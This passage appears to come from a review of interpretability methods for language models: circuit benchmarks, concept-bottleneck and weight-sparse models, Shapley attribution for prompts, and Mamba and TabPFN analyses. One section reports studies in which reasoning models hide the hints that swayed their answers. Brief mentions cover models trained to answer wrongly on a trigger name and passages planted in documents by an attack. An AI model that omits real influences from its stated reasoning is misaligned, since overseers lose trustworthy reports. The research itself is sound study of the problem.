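Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse for two reasons. First, researchers had measured the MLP layer's output, which mixes the neurons together. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second reason was the attribution method. Arora and colleagues replaced Integrated Gradients with RelP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. This method traces an output back through a network by treating its nonlinear steps as linear. RelP freezes attention patterns and divisors at their values for the prompt, much as circuit tracing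 does, and needs one backward pass instead of the ten needed by their version of Integrated Gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to pass both tests almost perfectly, and SAE features no longer had a clear advantage in circuit size.

The neurons could also help explain the model's intermediate steps. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, RelP found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

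Using neurons avoids the reconstruction errors of an SAE. But Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, so a circuit can be small by the benchmark's standards and still be hard to understand.

### Matryoshka attribution

In September 2026, a method that learns its ranking of components overtook the others on the benchmark. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) starts by giving every component a score of zero. At each training step, the method picks a random number k and keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components. It blends the other components' values with those from a counterfactual prompt, then adjusts the scores to help the model keep its original answer. Because k keeps changing, the final ranking has to work for circuits of every size, each nested inside the next.

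The method is closely related to Integrated Gradients. At the first step all scores are equal, so every component keeps the same fraction of its original value and the model runs partway between the two prompts. Averaging over k then averages gradients along a path between them. Arora and colleagues proved that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores equal those of a version of Integrated Gradients. Further training can improve on these scores. They add that the impossibility theorem for feature attribution doesn't apply to the result, partly because the method optimises the task directly.

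Its average score on the benchmark's private test set was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It was therefore much better at finding components that promote the right answer. But the score is CPR, so 5.6 also means the circuits exaggerate the full model's preference several times over.

Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR because very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for poor values at others. CPR also gives most of its weight to large circuits. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. Arora and colleagues propose a score called compactness, which gives small circuits more weight and measures only whether the circuit favours the right answer. On this score, their method's lead largely disappears, and Integrated Gradients does slightly better for some kinds of component.

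Rankings learned on one task sometimes worked on another. In Llama, a ranking learned on subtraction transferred well to addition and to sums with months. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that most methods run a new search for every combination of model and task. It proposes training a separate network on known circuits to predict new ones, though its results are preliminary.

### What a high score leaves out

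All these methods can show that a head matters to the answer "Anna" without showing whether it copies names, detects repetition or does something else. Wang and colleagues needed further experiments to show that the name movers in GPT-2 Small copy names. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), researchers have largely automated the search for important components, but explaining what those components do still mostly requires human analysis. The paper introduces the first benchmark for AI agents that attempt such explanations. Until such tests are common, a high rank on a circuit benchmark is evidence only that a method locates important components well.

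The counterfactual prompt also determines which components a method can find. In the formula for attribution patching, a component whose activation is the same on both prompts has a′ − a = 0, so it scores zero however much the model relies on it. Suppose one head's activation depends only on whether the second name is repeated. A researcher could pair the sentence about Anna and Tom with one about Maria and Paul in which Paul hands over the keys. The second name is repeated in both, so the head scores zero. If the researcher instead changes only the second "Tom" to "Maria", no name is repeated in the counterfactual, and the head can score high.

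Mueller and colleagues write that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, and they use the same fixed pairs of inputs to test every method. This makes the ranking fair, but it ties each circuit to a particular contrast. Users of SHAP face a similar choice when they pick a baseline for absent features, so a student who has learned to ask what a SHAP value is compared with should ask the same about a circuit.

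The choice of output measure matters in the same way. A logit difference suits questions with one right and one wrong answer, but other behaviours need a different measure. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates towards it. The paper defines a measure of anchoring and checks that it tracks the model's behaviour before using it to look for the components responsible.

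## Experiments with language models trained to be interpretable

The circuits and rankings described so far come from networks that developers trained only for performance. A few teams have instead trained language models to be easier to explain. These models are a good test of whether "intrinsic" is still a useful category for transformers, since nearly all explanations of transformers have been post-hoc.

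### "By design" with billions of parameters

The textbook's intrinsically interpretable models are easy to read mainly because they are small. Examples are short decision trees and sparse linear models, which give most input features a weight of zero. A language model that small would be useless, so developers can make only part of a large one readable and have to choose which part.

In Molnar's book, *Methods Overview* lists the neural network ProtoViT as interpretable by design because it classifies an image by a weighted sum of prototypes, which are special images from its training data. A user can read the sum, but a deep network still computes how well the image matches each prototype.

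The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* sets two requirements for intrinsic interpretability in larger models. The interpretable components must lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output, and developers must build the transparency into the architecture and training. The name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small would meet the first requirement, since researchers know what they do and patching them changes the answer, but they don't meet the second.

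The survey's description of the Backpack language model shows a compromise that recurs in later designs. The model gives every word in its vocabulary several "sense vectors", which are the same in every text. It then scores candidates for the next word from a weighted sum:

Σ αᵢ(x) vᵢ

The vᵢ are the sense vectors of the words so far, so a researcher can study each one once and reuse the result. The weights αᵢ(x) depend on the whole text x, and to learn why one sense got a large weight, the researcher has to investigate the network that computed the weights.

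#### Concept bottlenecks

Sense vectors come without names, but in a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues formalised in 2020, people choose and name the intermediate units. One function predicts these concepts from the input, and a second predicts the output from the concepts alone. A classifier of film reviews might first assign numbers to "praises the acting" and "finds the plot dull", then combine the numbers into a verdict.

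A strict bottleneck discards any information that its list of concepts doesn't cover, which usually reduces accuracy. Hybrid versions therefore add a side channel that carries other information to the output. CB-LLM, a hybrid language model, uses adversarial training to remove concept-related information from the side channel. The survey still classifies such models as intrinsic, but acknowledges that their explanations match their computation less closely than those of a strict bottleneck.

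Even without a side channel, a unit that predicts a concept well can also encode something else, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out. Suppose the unit for "praises the acting" is 0.90 for comedies and 0.95 for dramas. Both values mean yes, but the second function could use the gap to treat the genres differently. The paper proposes a training penalty on any information a unit holds beyond its concept.

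### Steerling-8B

The largest test of the idea so far is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs described in August 2026. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting only the next one, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens.

Between the transformer layers (the backbone) and the output step sits a concept module. It splits the backbone's final vector h into three parts:

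h = k + u + ε

Each known concept has a name and a learned direction, and k is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the concept's activation. The vector u is the same kind of sum for about 100,000 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output step is linear, the logit of a token y splits in the same way, with W as that token's output weights:

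logit of y = k·W + u·W + ε·W

Suppose the token is "goal". The concept "football" has an activation of 0.9, and its direction matches the token's weights with a strength of 2, so it contributes 1.8 to the token's logit. Another known concept contributes −0.2, the unlabelled concepts 0.7 and the residual 0.3, so the logit is 2.6 in total. If someone sets "football" to zero at this point and holds the rest fixed, the logit falls by exactly 1.8.

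The split is exact only because ε is defined as the remainder, so the three parts would add up to h for any concepts, including random ones. A researcher could get an equally exact split of an ordinary model's final vector by fitting an SAE to it and keeping the reconstruction error as a third part. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large residual would make the split exact but practically uninformative. Training adds pressure for the named part to contribute substantially.

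#### Naming the concepts

Madsen and colleagues put much of their effort into naming the concepts. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. This left a library of 33,732 concepts. A smaller network then labelled the whole training corpus with these concepts.

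A language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless cluster, so the team also tested people. Nine annotators saw only the words most associated with each of 100 concepts, and in 55% of their ratings they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. In a blind comparison of 34 concepts, annotators rated the library's names at 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by other people at 3.50. The library's names therefore seem about as good as human ones, though the sample was small and the comparison tested only whether names fit words in the corpus, not whether they fit what the trained model computes.

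During training, one penalty pushes the activations of the known concepts to match the passage labels. Another pushes the unlabelled concepts to reconstruct what the known ones miss, and a third discourages overlap between the two groups. At first, the model often receives the correct concepts in place of its own predictions, which makes it harder to encode extra information in them. Training also randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model learns not to rely on it.

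To see how well this worked, the researchers measured the size of the contributions from k and u as a share of the contributions from all three parts. The average was about 88%, but this measure counts the unlabelled concepts as explained. In the "goal" example it would also be 88%, although the known concepts supply only 62%. Removing the residual would have raised the score to 100%, but the team kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

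#### The case against post-hoc methods

Madsen and colleagues grant that each post-hoc method can succeed in a given case. Their complaint is that none comes with a guarantee, because ordinary training rewards only prediction. It doesn't ask a network to use the directions a probe finds, or to respond sensibly when an analyst replaces a word with a blank it has never seen. They propose five conditions for an inherently interpretable model:

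- **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the computation.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the altered states that the intervention creates.
- **Interpretation:** the names accurately describe the variables.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

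The argument is strongest on validity. To hide a word from an ordinary model, an analyst has to replace it with something, and the model's output may change only because the replacement is unusual. Masked tokens appeared throughout Steerling-8B's training, so masking a word doesn't give it unusual input.

The scores for input words still come from Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method, with the mask as the baseline. The method runs the model on blends of the mask's vector and the word's vector, but masking during training produces only one or the other, so the model was never trained on the blends. For this part of the explanation, designing the model to be interpretable has improved a post-hoc method but not replaced it.

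The argument is weaker against explanations that researchers test by intervention. Researchers can check agreement by comparing predicted effects with measured ones, as Ameisen and colleagues did for attribution graphs. These checks provide evidence after training but no advance guarantee. Steerling-8B needs the same kind of evidence for interpretation and coverage, since no equation ensures that a name is right or that the residual stays small.

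Steering means adding a concept's direction inside the model to push the text towards that concept. The team's steering tests show that a model can have a native variable for a concept without the variable being controllable. After the main training run, roughly a third of the tested concepts never activated, however strongly the team injected the direction. Describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency than steering did. The researchers attributed this to the lack of such injections in training, and steering improved after they added short phases of practice.

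#### The opaque backbone

The most serious objection to calling the whole model interpretable is that nearly all of the computation happens before the concept module, which holds about 4% of the parameters. Splitting a logit by concept shows that "football" contributed 1.8 to the logit for "goal", but not how the backbone computed from the text that football was relevant.

Madsen and colleagues accept that inherent interpretability doesn't cover every neuron or attention head. They call it a guarantee for specified questions. This is reasonable for a user who wants to know which topics influenced a passage or to suppress one of them, but it offers little to someone who asks how a model completes the sentence about the keys. The library consists mostly of topics and styles found in passages of text, and few of those would distinguish "Anna" from "Tom". The unlabelled concepts or the residual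 would probably have to represent the difference, and finding the steps that led to it would require patching, as in GPT-2 Small.

Steerling-8B's backbone computes the concept activations from the text, so an explanation that stops at those activations leaves out most of what the model does. A linear regression doesn't explain its inputs either, but the bank's columns come from outside the model. By Molnar's levels, Steerling-8B's last step is interpretable by design and partly explains each prediction, while the rest of the model can be explained only with post-hoc methods.

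#### What the concept module costs

To measure how much the module reduces capability, Madsen and colleagues trained small next-token and diffusion models with and without it, over three orders of magnitude of compute. The loss of the best next-token models fell with compute C in proportion to C^−0.060 without the module and C^−0.070 with it. For diffusion models the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. The curves are steeper with the module because the library has a fixed size, so it makes up about 89% of a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone and worsens the performance of the smallest models. The steeper curves are therefore not evidence that the module helps, but there is also no sign in these results that it reduces capability more at larger scales.

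The team's four interpretability measures also improved with compute. Three track things that the training directly rewards. For the fourth, a language model judges whether the tokens a concept promotes match its name, and Steerling-8B scored 3.77 out of 5.

The team compared Steerling-8B's benchmark scores with those of open models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025, whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table shows average scores in per cent.

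| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | After instruction tuning, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six other base models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 10% below them. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, it is about a quarter below the average of the five remaining peers. These models also differ in data and training methods, so the gaps can't be attributed to the module alone. The scaling experiments are better evidence of the module's effect because they kept the backbone the same. Together, the results suggest that the loss in performance is modest for a model of this size, but nobody has yet tried the method on a frontier model.

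*From Found to Designed* (2026) argues that developers should treat concepts as a basic design choice, alongside tokenisation and attention. Steerling-8B makes the proposal credible, but placing concepts at the end of a network leaves its earlier layers unchanged.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted every layer instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. They started with a fully connected network and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others, so the restriction discourages superposition.

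The training does not specify what any neuron should mean. To find out, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do it with all the others fixed at their average values. At the same overall prediction loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in an ordinary dense one. Performance dropped severely when they deleted the circuit and kept the rest of the network, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

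One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark.

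Here a reader can follow individual weights, whereas the circuit for "Anna" consists of whole attention heads that each contain many thousands.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Two brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted, correctly, that the model would fail to recognise nesting in long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

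#### The loss of capability

At a fixed number of parameters, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off. But Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable ability, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still described that limit as a challenge.

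The team also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two with "bridges", which translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the dense model, it became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The team calls these results preliminary.

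#### Follow-up work

A small, readable circuit can still misdescribe the model. Jacob Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues and presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't match the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues had already warned that replacing nodes with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Each circuit therefore still needs to be tested, even in a sparse network.

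Other researchers have examined single weights without starting from a task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an explanation that passes two checks, and that this isn't true of dense models. Leo Gao (2025) called the circuits in the original work "global rather than datapoint dependent" in a post announcing it, but each circuit covers only one task, and a weight in the circuit for quotation marks can do something else in other code. Explanations of single weights could hold for any text the model processes, which is closer to Molnar's "global".

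#### Interpretable by design, explained afterwards

Weight-sparse transformers meet Molnar's definition of interpretable "by design", or intrinsic, because the training algorithm can return only sparse models. Explaining the trained model still requires post-hoc analysis, in which someone prunes it and works out what the remaining neurons do. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits they studied closely, and they tested their descriptions with activation patching.

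The two labels conflict less in small models because the columns already have names. Steerling-8B takes names from its library but leaves most of its structure unrestricted, while a weight-sparse transformer has a simple structure but no names. To learn what design has contributed, a reader has to ask whether training fixed the names or the structure.

Gao also values the restriction for a different reason from the textbook's, since he sees the sparse model mainly as a tool for circuit research. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he describes having to train an interpretable model as a downside that the team accepts because the approach produces very clean circuits.

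### Chain-of-thought as an explanation

Reasoning models write out a chain-of-thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. This text might seem the most natural intrinsic explanation, because its later tokens and the final answer depend on its earlier tokens. Lanham and colleagues tested this dependence by cutting chains short and inserting mistakes, and found that how much the answers changed varied considerably from task to task.

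But attention heads can also take information straight from the question, bypassing the chain of thought, just as the side channel in a hybrid concept bottleneck carries information past the concepts. A chain can therefore contribute to the answer and still leave out something else that determined it.

Researchers measure such omissions with hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user favours C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint's influence:

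faithfulness rate = answers changed by a hint and acknowledging it / all answers changed by a hint

In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted them better than size did. Rates also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that appealed to someone's opinion.

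These percentages are rough, since the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer gets a much less complete account. Young takes the gap as evidence that models recognise the influence and suppress it, but a keyword search can also count passages where a model mentions a hint without acknowledging that it affected the answer. Even a rate of 100% would show only that a model reports hints of this kind, because the test doesn't check the other steps in its reasoning.

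Training can make a chain-of-thought more or less faithful to the model's actual reasoning. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Young also cites work in which training for consistent reasoning narrowed the gap between stated and actual reasoning. An ordinary chain-of-thought is not interpretable by design in Molnar's sense, because training does not restrict the model to computations that the text describes. It can still help people monitor a model, since a chain that omits some influences may reveal others.

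Lyu and colleagues closed the side channel for some problems with Faithful CoT, a framework in which a language model translates a question into a program and running the program produces the answer. For the cost of three tickets at 12 dollars each, the model writes 3 × 12 and the computer returns 36. The program fully explains how the answer follows from it, but the translation from question to program is as opaque as Steerling-8B's backbone. Young adds that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions, which nobody can translate into a program.

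## Tests across architectures, data types and levels of access

Most people who want to explain a language model had no say in its training, so they need methods that work on the model as it is. Researchers have now moved both model-agnostic and model-specific methods to new settings, and neither kind has matched expectations well. Molnar's *Methods Overview* calls flexibility the biggest strength of model-agnostic methods, because an analyst can replace the model and keep the method. The corresponding expectation for model-specific methods is that they should stop working when the model changes.

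### What a table supplies and a prompt does not

Model-agnostic methods need only inputs and outputs, but the classical ones also rely on properties of tabular data that text lacks.

Tabular data has fixed columns, so an analyst can shuffle temperature across days in Molnar's bike data or plot its average effect. In prompts, the second token may be "Anna" in one text and "is" in the next, so shuffling second tokens across a thousand prompts would measure nothing useful. Permutation importance and partial dependence therefore have no obvious equivalent for free text. Local methods still apply because an analyst can treat the parts of a single prompt as its features. These parts can be tokens, words, sentences or whole documents, and each choice gives a different explanation. Molnar notes the same freedom for images, where patches can replace pixels as features.

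A table also makes it easy to remove a value, since the analyst can substitute values from other rows. Deleting the second "Tom" from the sentence about the keys leaves "After Anna and Tom left the office, handed the keys to", which is ungrammatical. Analysts have tried replacing the word with a mask token, a vector of zeros or a word proposed by another language model. The word's score can change depending on which substitute they use.

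Finally, a model for tabular data usually outputs one number, whereas a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token and, after sampling, a text. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) uses the logit of the predicted class for classification and perplexity for generated answers. Perplexity here measures how improbable the original answer is under the model when parts of the prompt are hidden. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) needs only the text. It converts the answers to the full and the shortened prompt into vectors and computes their similarity.

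Sampling also breaks one of the guarantees that make Shapley values attractive. Suppose a prompt has two parts, A and B, and h is the score of the model's answer to a given subset of them. The Shapley values are

φ_A = ½[h(A) − h(∅)] + ½[h(A,B) − h(B)]

φ_B = ½[h(B) − h(∅)] + ½[h(A,B) − h(A)]

When the analyst adds the two formulas, h(A) and h(B) cancel, leaving h(A,B) − h(∅), the effect of the whole prompt. But if the analyst queries the model again for each formula, h(A) might be 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second, and the sum would be off by 0.1. Naudot and colleagues prevent this by storing the first result for each subset and reusing it. The values then sum correctly, but they still depend on the answers the model happened to give, so a second run could produce different values.

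### Shapley values for long prompts

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. The eight features in the bike data have 256 subsets. The sentence about the keys has 13 tokens, counting the comma, so it has 8,192 subsets. A prompt of 25 tokens has more than 33 million, and one of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tried every subset only for inputs with at most 25 features.

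The simplest remedy is to use larger parts. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) divides the instructions for an AI agent into five components, so calculating exact values requires only 32 combinations. The result can't show which sentence within a component mattered.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) starts with large groups of passages and narrows them down. To find the five most important of 200 passages, it divides them into ten groups of 20, scores each group, keeps the best five and splits each of those in two. It repeats these steps until only single passages remain, which takes at most six rounds. Ten groups have only 1,024 subsets, and the method can sample from these instead of trying them all.

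Wang and colleagues also changed how the scores are averaged, for a reason specific to text. If the model answers that Alice is taller than Charlie, the passage "Alice is taller than Bob" matters mostly when "Bob is taller than Charlie" is also present. In a long context, many subsets lack the second passage, so averaging over all of them lowers the first passage's score. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%. This helped it find 89% of the malicious passages that one attack had planted in a set of documents, but the resulting scores are no longer Shapley values and lack their guarantees.

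ProxySPEX looks for such combinations directly. It hides random sets of words, records the model's output for each, and trains boosted decision trees to predict the output from the words that remained. This effectively turns one prompt into a table, with a row for each altered copy and a column for each word. It worked on prompts of several hundred words with about a tenth as many model calls as its predecessor, which needed around 20,000 for 100 features. It also reproduced the language models' outputs roughly 15–25% more faithfully than a linear model that scores each word separately.

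Butler and colleagues ran the same procedure on attention heads in Llama-3.1 8B, with a column for each head. The interactions it found between heads let the researchers remove more heads than they could with a linear model. The method counts as model-agnostic when its columns are words, but it needs access to the model's internals when the columns are heads.

Thies and colleagues added a correction for the difference between the trees and the model. Their method had lower errors than earlier estimators across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs. The correction is most useful below about 30 features, and in longer prompts it can make estimates of interactions worse unless the analyst can run the model very many times. A version without the correction can handle more than 1,000 features. The amount of computation is therefore a smaller obstacle than the formula suggests, if the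 user accepts an approximation.

### Attribution methods compared on language models

Scores that take little compute are useful only if they are accurate. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares eight methods and a random baseline on a Llama model and a Mistral model. It first corrects a popular test in which a word's score sets the probability of keeping it. Methods with higher average scores do better in that test because they keep more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and beat six of the seven methods tested.

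Their corrected version makes every method keep the same expected share of words. It tests whether keeping the important words preserves the output and whether removing them changes it. When the important words were kept, all eight methods beat random scores on average, but none clearly led on both models. When they were removed, three of the eight methods did worse than random scores on one model, and two did on the other. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, came first in the removal test.

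Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the methods rank words badly or because the models need a lot of context to do the tasks. The test also removes a word by replacing its vector with zeros, which never happens in natural text, so the problem of removal affects the evaluation as well as the methods.

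One method in the comparison, ReAGent, is model-agnostic according to its developers. It uses another language model to generate replacement words. It did worst of the eight methods at finding words that preserve the output, though Huang and Chan had reduced its settings to save computation. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, a much smaller, qualitative comparison, also found its model-agnostic method, SHAP, the most awkward. SHAP needed reshaped inputs to run on a small transformer, and its scores varied noticeably between runs, while Integrated Gradients was more stable.

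Results are better when the question is narrower. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) looks for the part of a prompt responsible for a specific failure, such as ignoring an instruction to use no commas. Altering the tokens that either of two relevance-propagation methods ranked highest fixed the failure in all 60 such cases, and altering those that plain gradients ranked highest fixed it in 96.7%.

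### Transformer methods on recurrent models

If methods for transformers were as specific as their label suggests, they would fail on Mamba, a state-space model that processes language without attention. A transformer can look back at every earlier token. Mamba compresses what it has read into a state of fixed size and updates it at each token:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

Here hₜ is the state after token t and xₜ is the new input. Aₜ determines how much of the old state to keep, Bₜ determines how much of the input to add, and both depend on the text. Each layer also has a short convolution, which mixes a token with the few tokens just before it. RWKV is another recurrent model that competes with transformers.

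In 2024, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three methods on these models:

- Steering vectors worked without changes to the method but had somewhat weaker effects on Mamba than on a transformer trained on the same data.
- The tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, also worked. It requires layers that add their output to a running total, and Mamba has those.
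- Probes recovered correct answers from models that the researchers had trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared. A logistic-regression probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer, where 0.5 is chance.

The researchers then adapted steering to use the recurrent state, which has no counterpart in a transformer. Changing the state also changed behaviour, though combining the two kinds of steering added little. Their results show that information is accessible in similar ways, but they didn't test circuits, so the results don't show whether the models compute in similar ways.

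#### Same task, different steps

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with small models trained from scratch. The task was associative recall, in which a model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", then the query "C", and must produce "3". A transformer can solve this by induction. Its first layer copies the key, C, to the position of the value, 3, where the second layer can find it.

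The researchers corrupted the key, then patched one token's original activation back in before the second layer. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in per cent, for the largest models. Based combines short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less computation.

| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 | 4.8 | 100 | 4.3 |
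| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

In the transformer and the Based model, the link between key and value is stored at the value, as induction predicts. In Mamba, the first layer has already retrieved the answer by the time it reaches the query. Accuracy alone would have shown that Mamba was slightly worse, but not that it worked differently.

Further patching inside Mamba's layers showed a smaller difference. The short convolution carries the key forward, and the state-space component then retrieves the value, so one layer does both steps of something like induction. When Arora and colleagues removed the convolution, Mamba couldn't learn the task. On a harder task with nested structure, Mamba without convolutions learned a two-layer mechanism much like the transformer's. So an architecture makes some mechanisms easier to learn but doesn't determine which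 one a model will use.

Studies of pretrained models also disagree about how similar the two architectures are. *Towards Universality* (2024) reports that most SAE features in Mamba and a transformer are quite similar, and that their induction circuits are analogous except for an "Off-by-One" difference. The paper didn't quantify how similar the circuits are.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, found that disrupting selected activations made Mamba worse at recalling each of the nine kinds of fact they tested, but made the transformer better at seven of them. They conclude that Mamba stores facts in a few overlapping places. But they selected Mamba's activations by how strongly these respond to the recurrent update, which transformers lack, so the two disruptions may not be comparable.

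#### What needed adapting

| Method | On recurrent models |
|---|---|
| Probes, tuned lens, steering vectors | Worked largely unchanged |
| Activation patching | Same procedure, but with changes to the models' code |
| SAEs | Usable on ordinary activations, with new designs for the recurrent state |
| Attention maps | No direct equivalent |

The code changes were needed because fast implementations of Mamba don't expose the values inside a layer. Arora and colleagues loaded the trained weights into a slower version and confirmed that it gave the same results. *WriteSAE* (2026) describes an SAE designed for recurrent state.

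Mohan and colleagues calculated how strongly each earlier token influences a later one through Mamba's state, and used this in place of attention maps. The resulting grid looks like an attention pattern, but Mamba never computes it to make predictions. They also used a small SAE that compresses 768 activations into 230 features, whereas most SAEs have more features than inputs. "Attention" and "SAE" may therefore not have their usual meanings in a study of Mamba.

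The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that earlier work on transformers has not addressed how to trace causes through successive updates of the state or whether the state contains superposition. It also says that circuit descriptions written for transformers don't carry over directly to the image classifiers where circuit analysis began.

### Transformers that read tables

TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, allows the opposite test. Its developers trained it on a huge number of artificial datasets. To use it on Molnar's penguins, an analyst supplies the rows for penguins of known sex together with a row for a new penguin. The model predicts the new penguin's sex by learning from the table without changing its weights, as a language model learns from examples in a prompt.

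The classical methods work again when the input is a table with columns. Thies and colleagues included TabPFN among the models they explained and needed no special version of their method. Measuring a column's importance by leaving it out normally requires retraining the model, but with TabPFN an analyst only has to supply a table without that column. Until recently, interpretability research on TabPFN was mostly about feature importance, according to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026).

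Methods developed for language models work on TabPFN too. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* uses probes to look for intermediate results when the model has to learn a formula with several arithmetic steps, and to track how the answer forms across layers. It concludes that the model performs structured internal computation, but probes alone can't show that the model uses the intermediate results. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) addresses this gap by intervening on attention heads to find which are responsible for specific computations.

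*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) finds that TabPFN and TabICL, two similar models, reach their answers differently. TabPFN takes a weighted vote among known examples. If it gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three known penguins, and the first two are female, "female" gets 0.8. TabICL instead forms a typical representation of each class and picks the class closest to the new row. TabICL's attention heads are also redundant individually but necessary together, so removing them one at a time would make them all look unimportant.

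A Shapley value could show that bill length raised the probability of "female" in both models, but not that one model compared the new penguin with individual birds and the other with a typical female. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) make the vote explain the prediction by replacing the last layer, so that every prediction is a weighted average of the known labels. They report performance on a par with existing models on 55 datasets. A user can see which rows counted, but the layers that determine the weights remain opaque.

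#### Data type and architecture

These experiments make it possible to separate two causes that comparisons of random forests with language models confuse.

| | Tables | Text |
|---|---|---|
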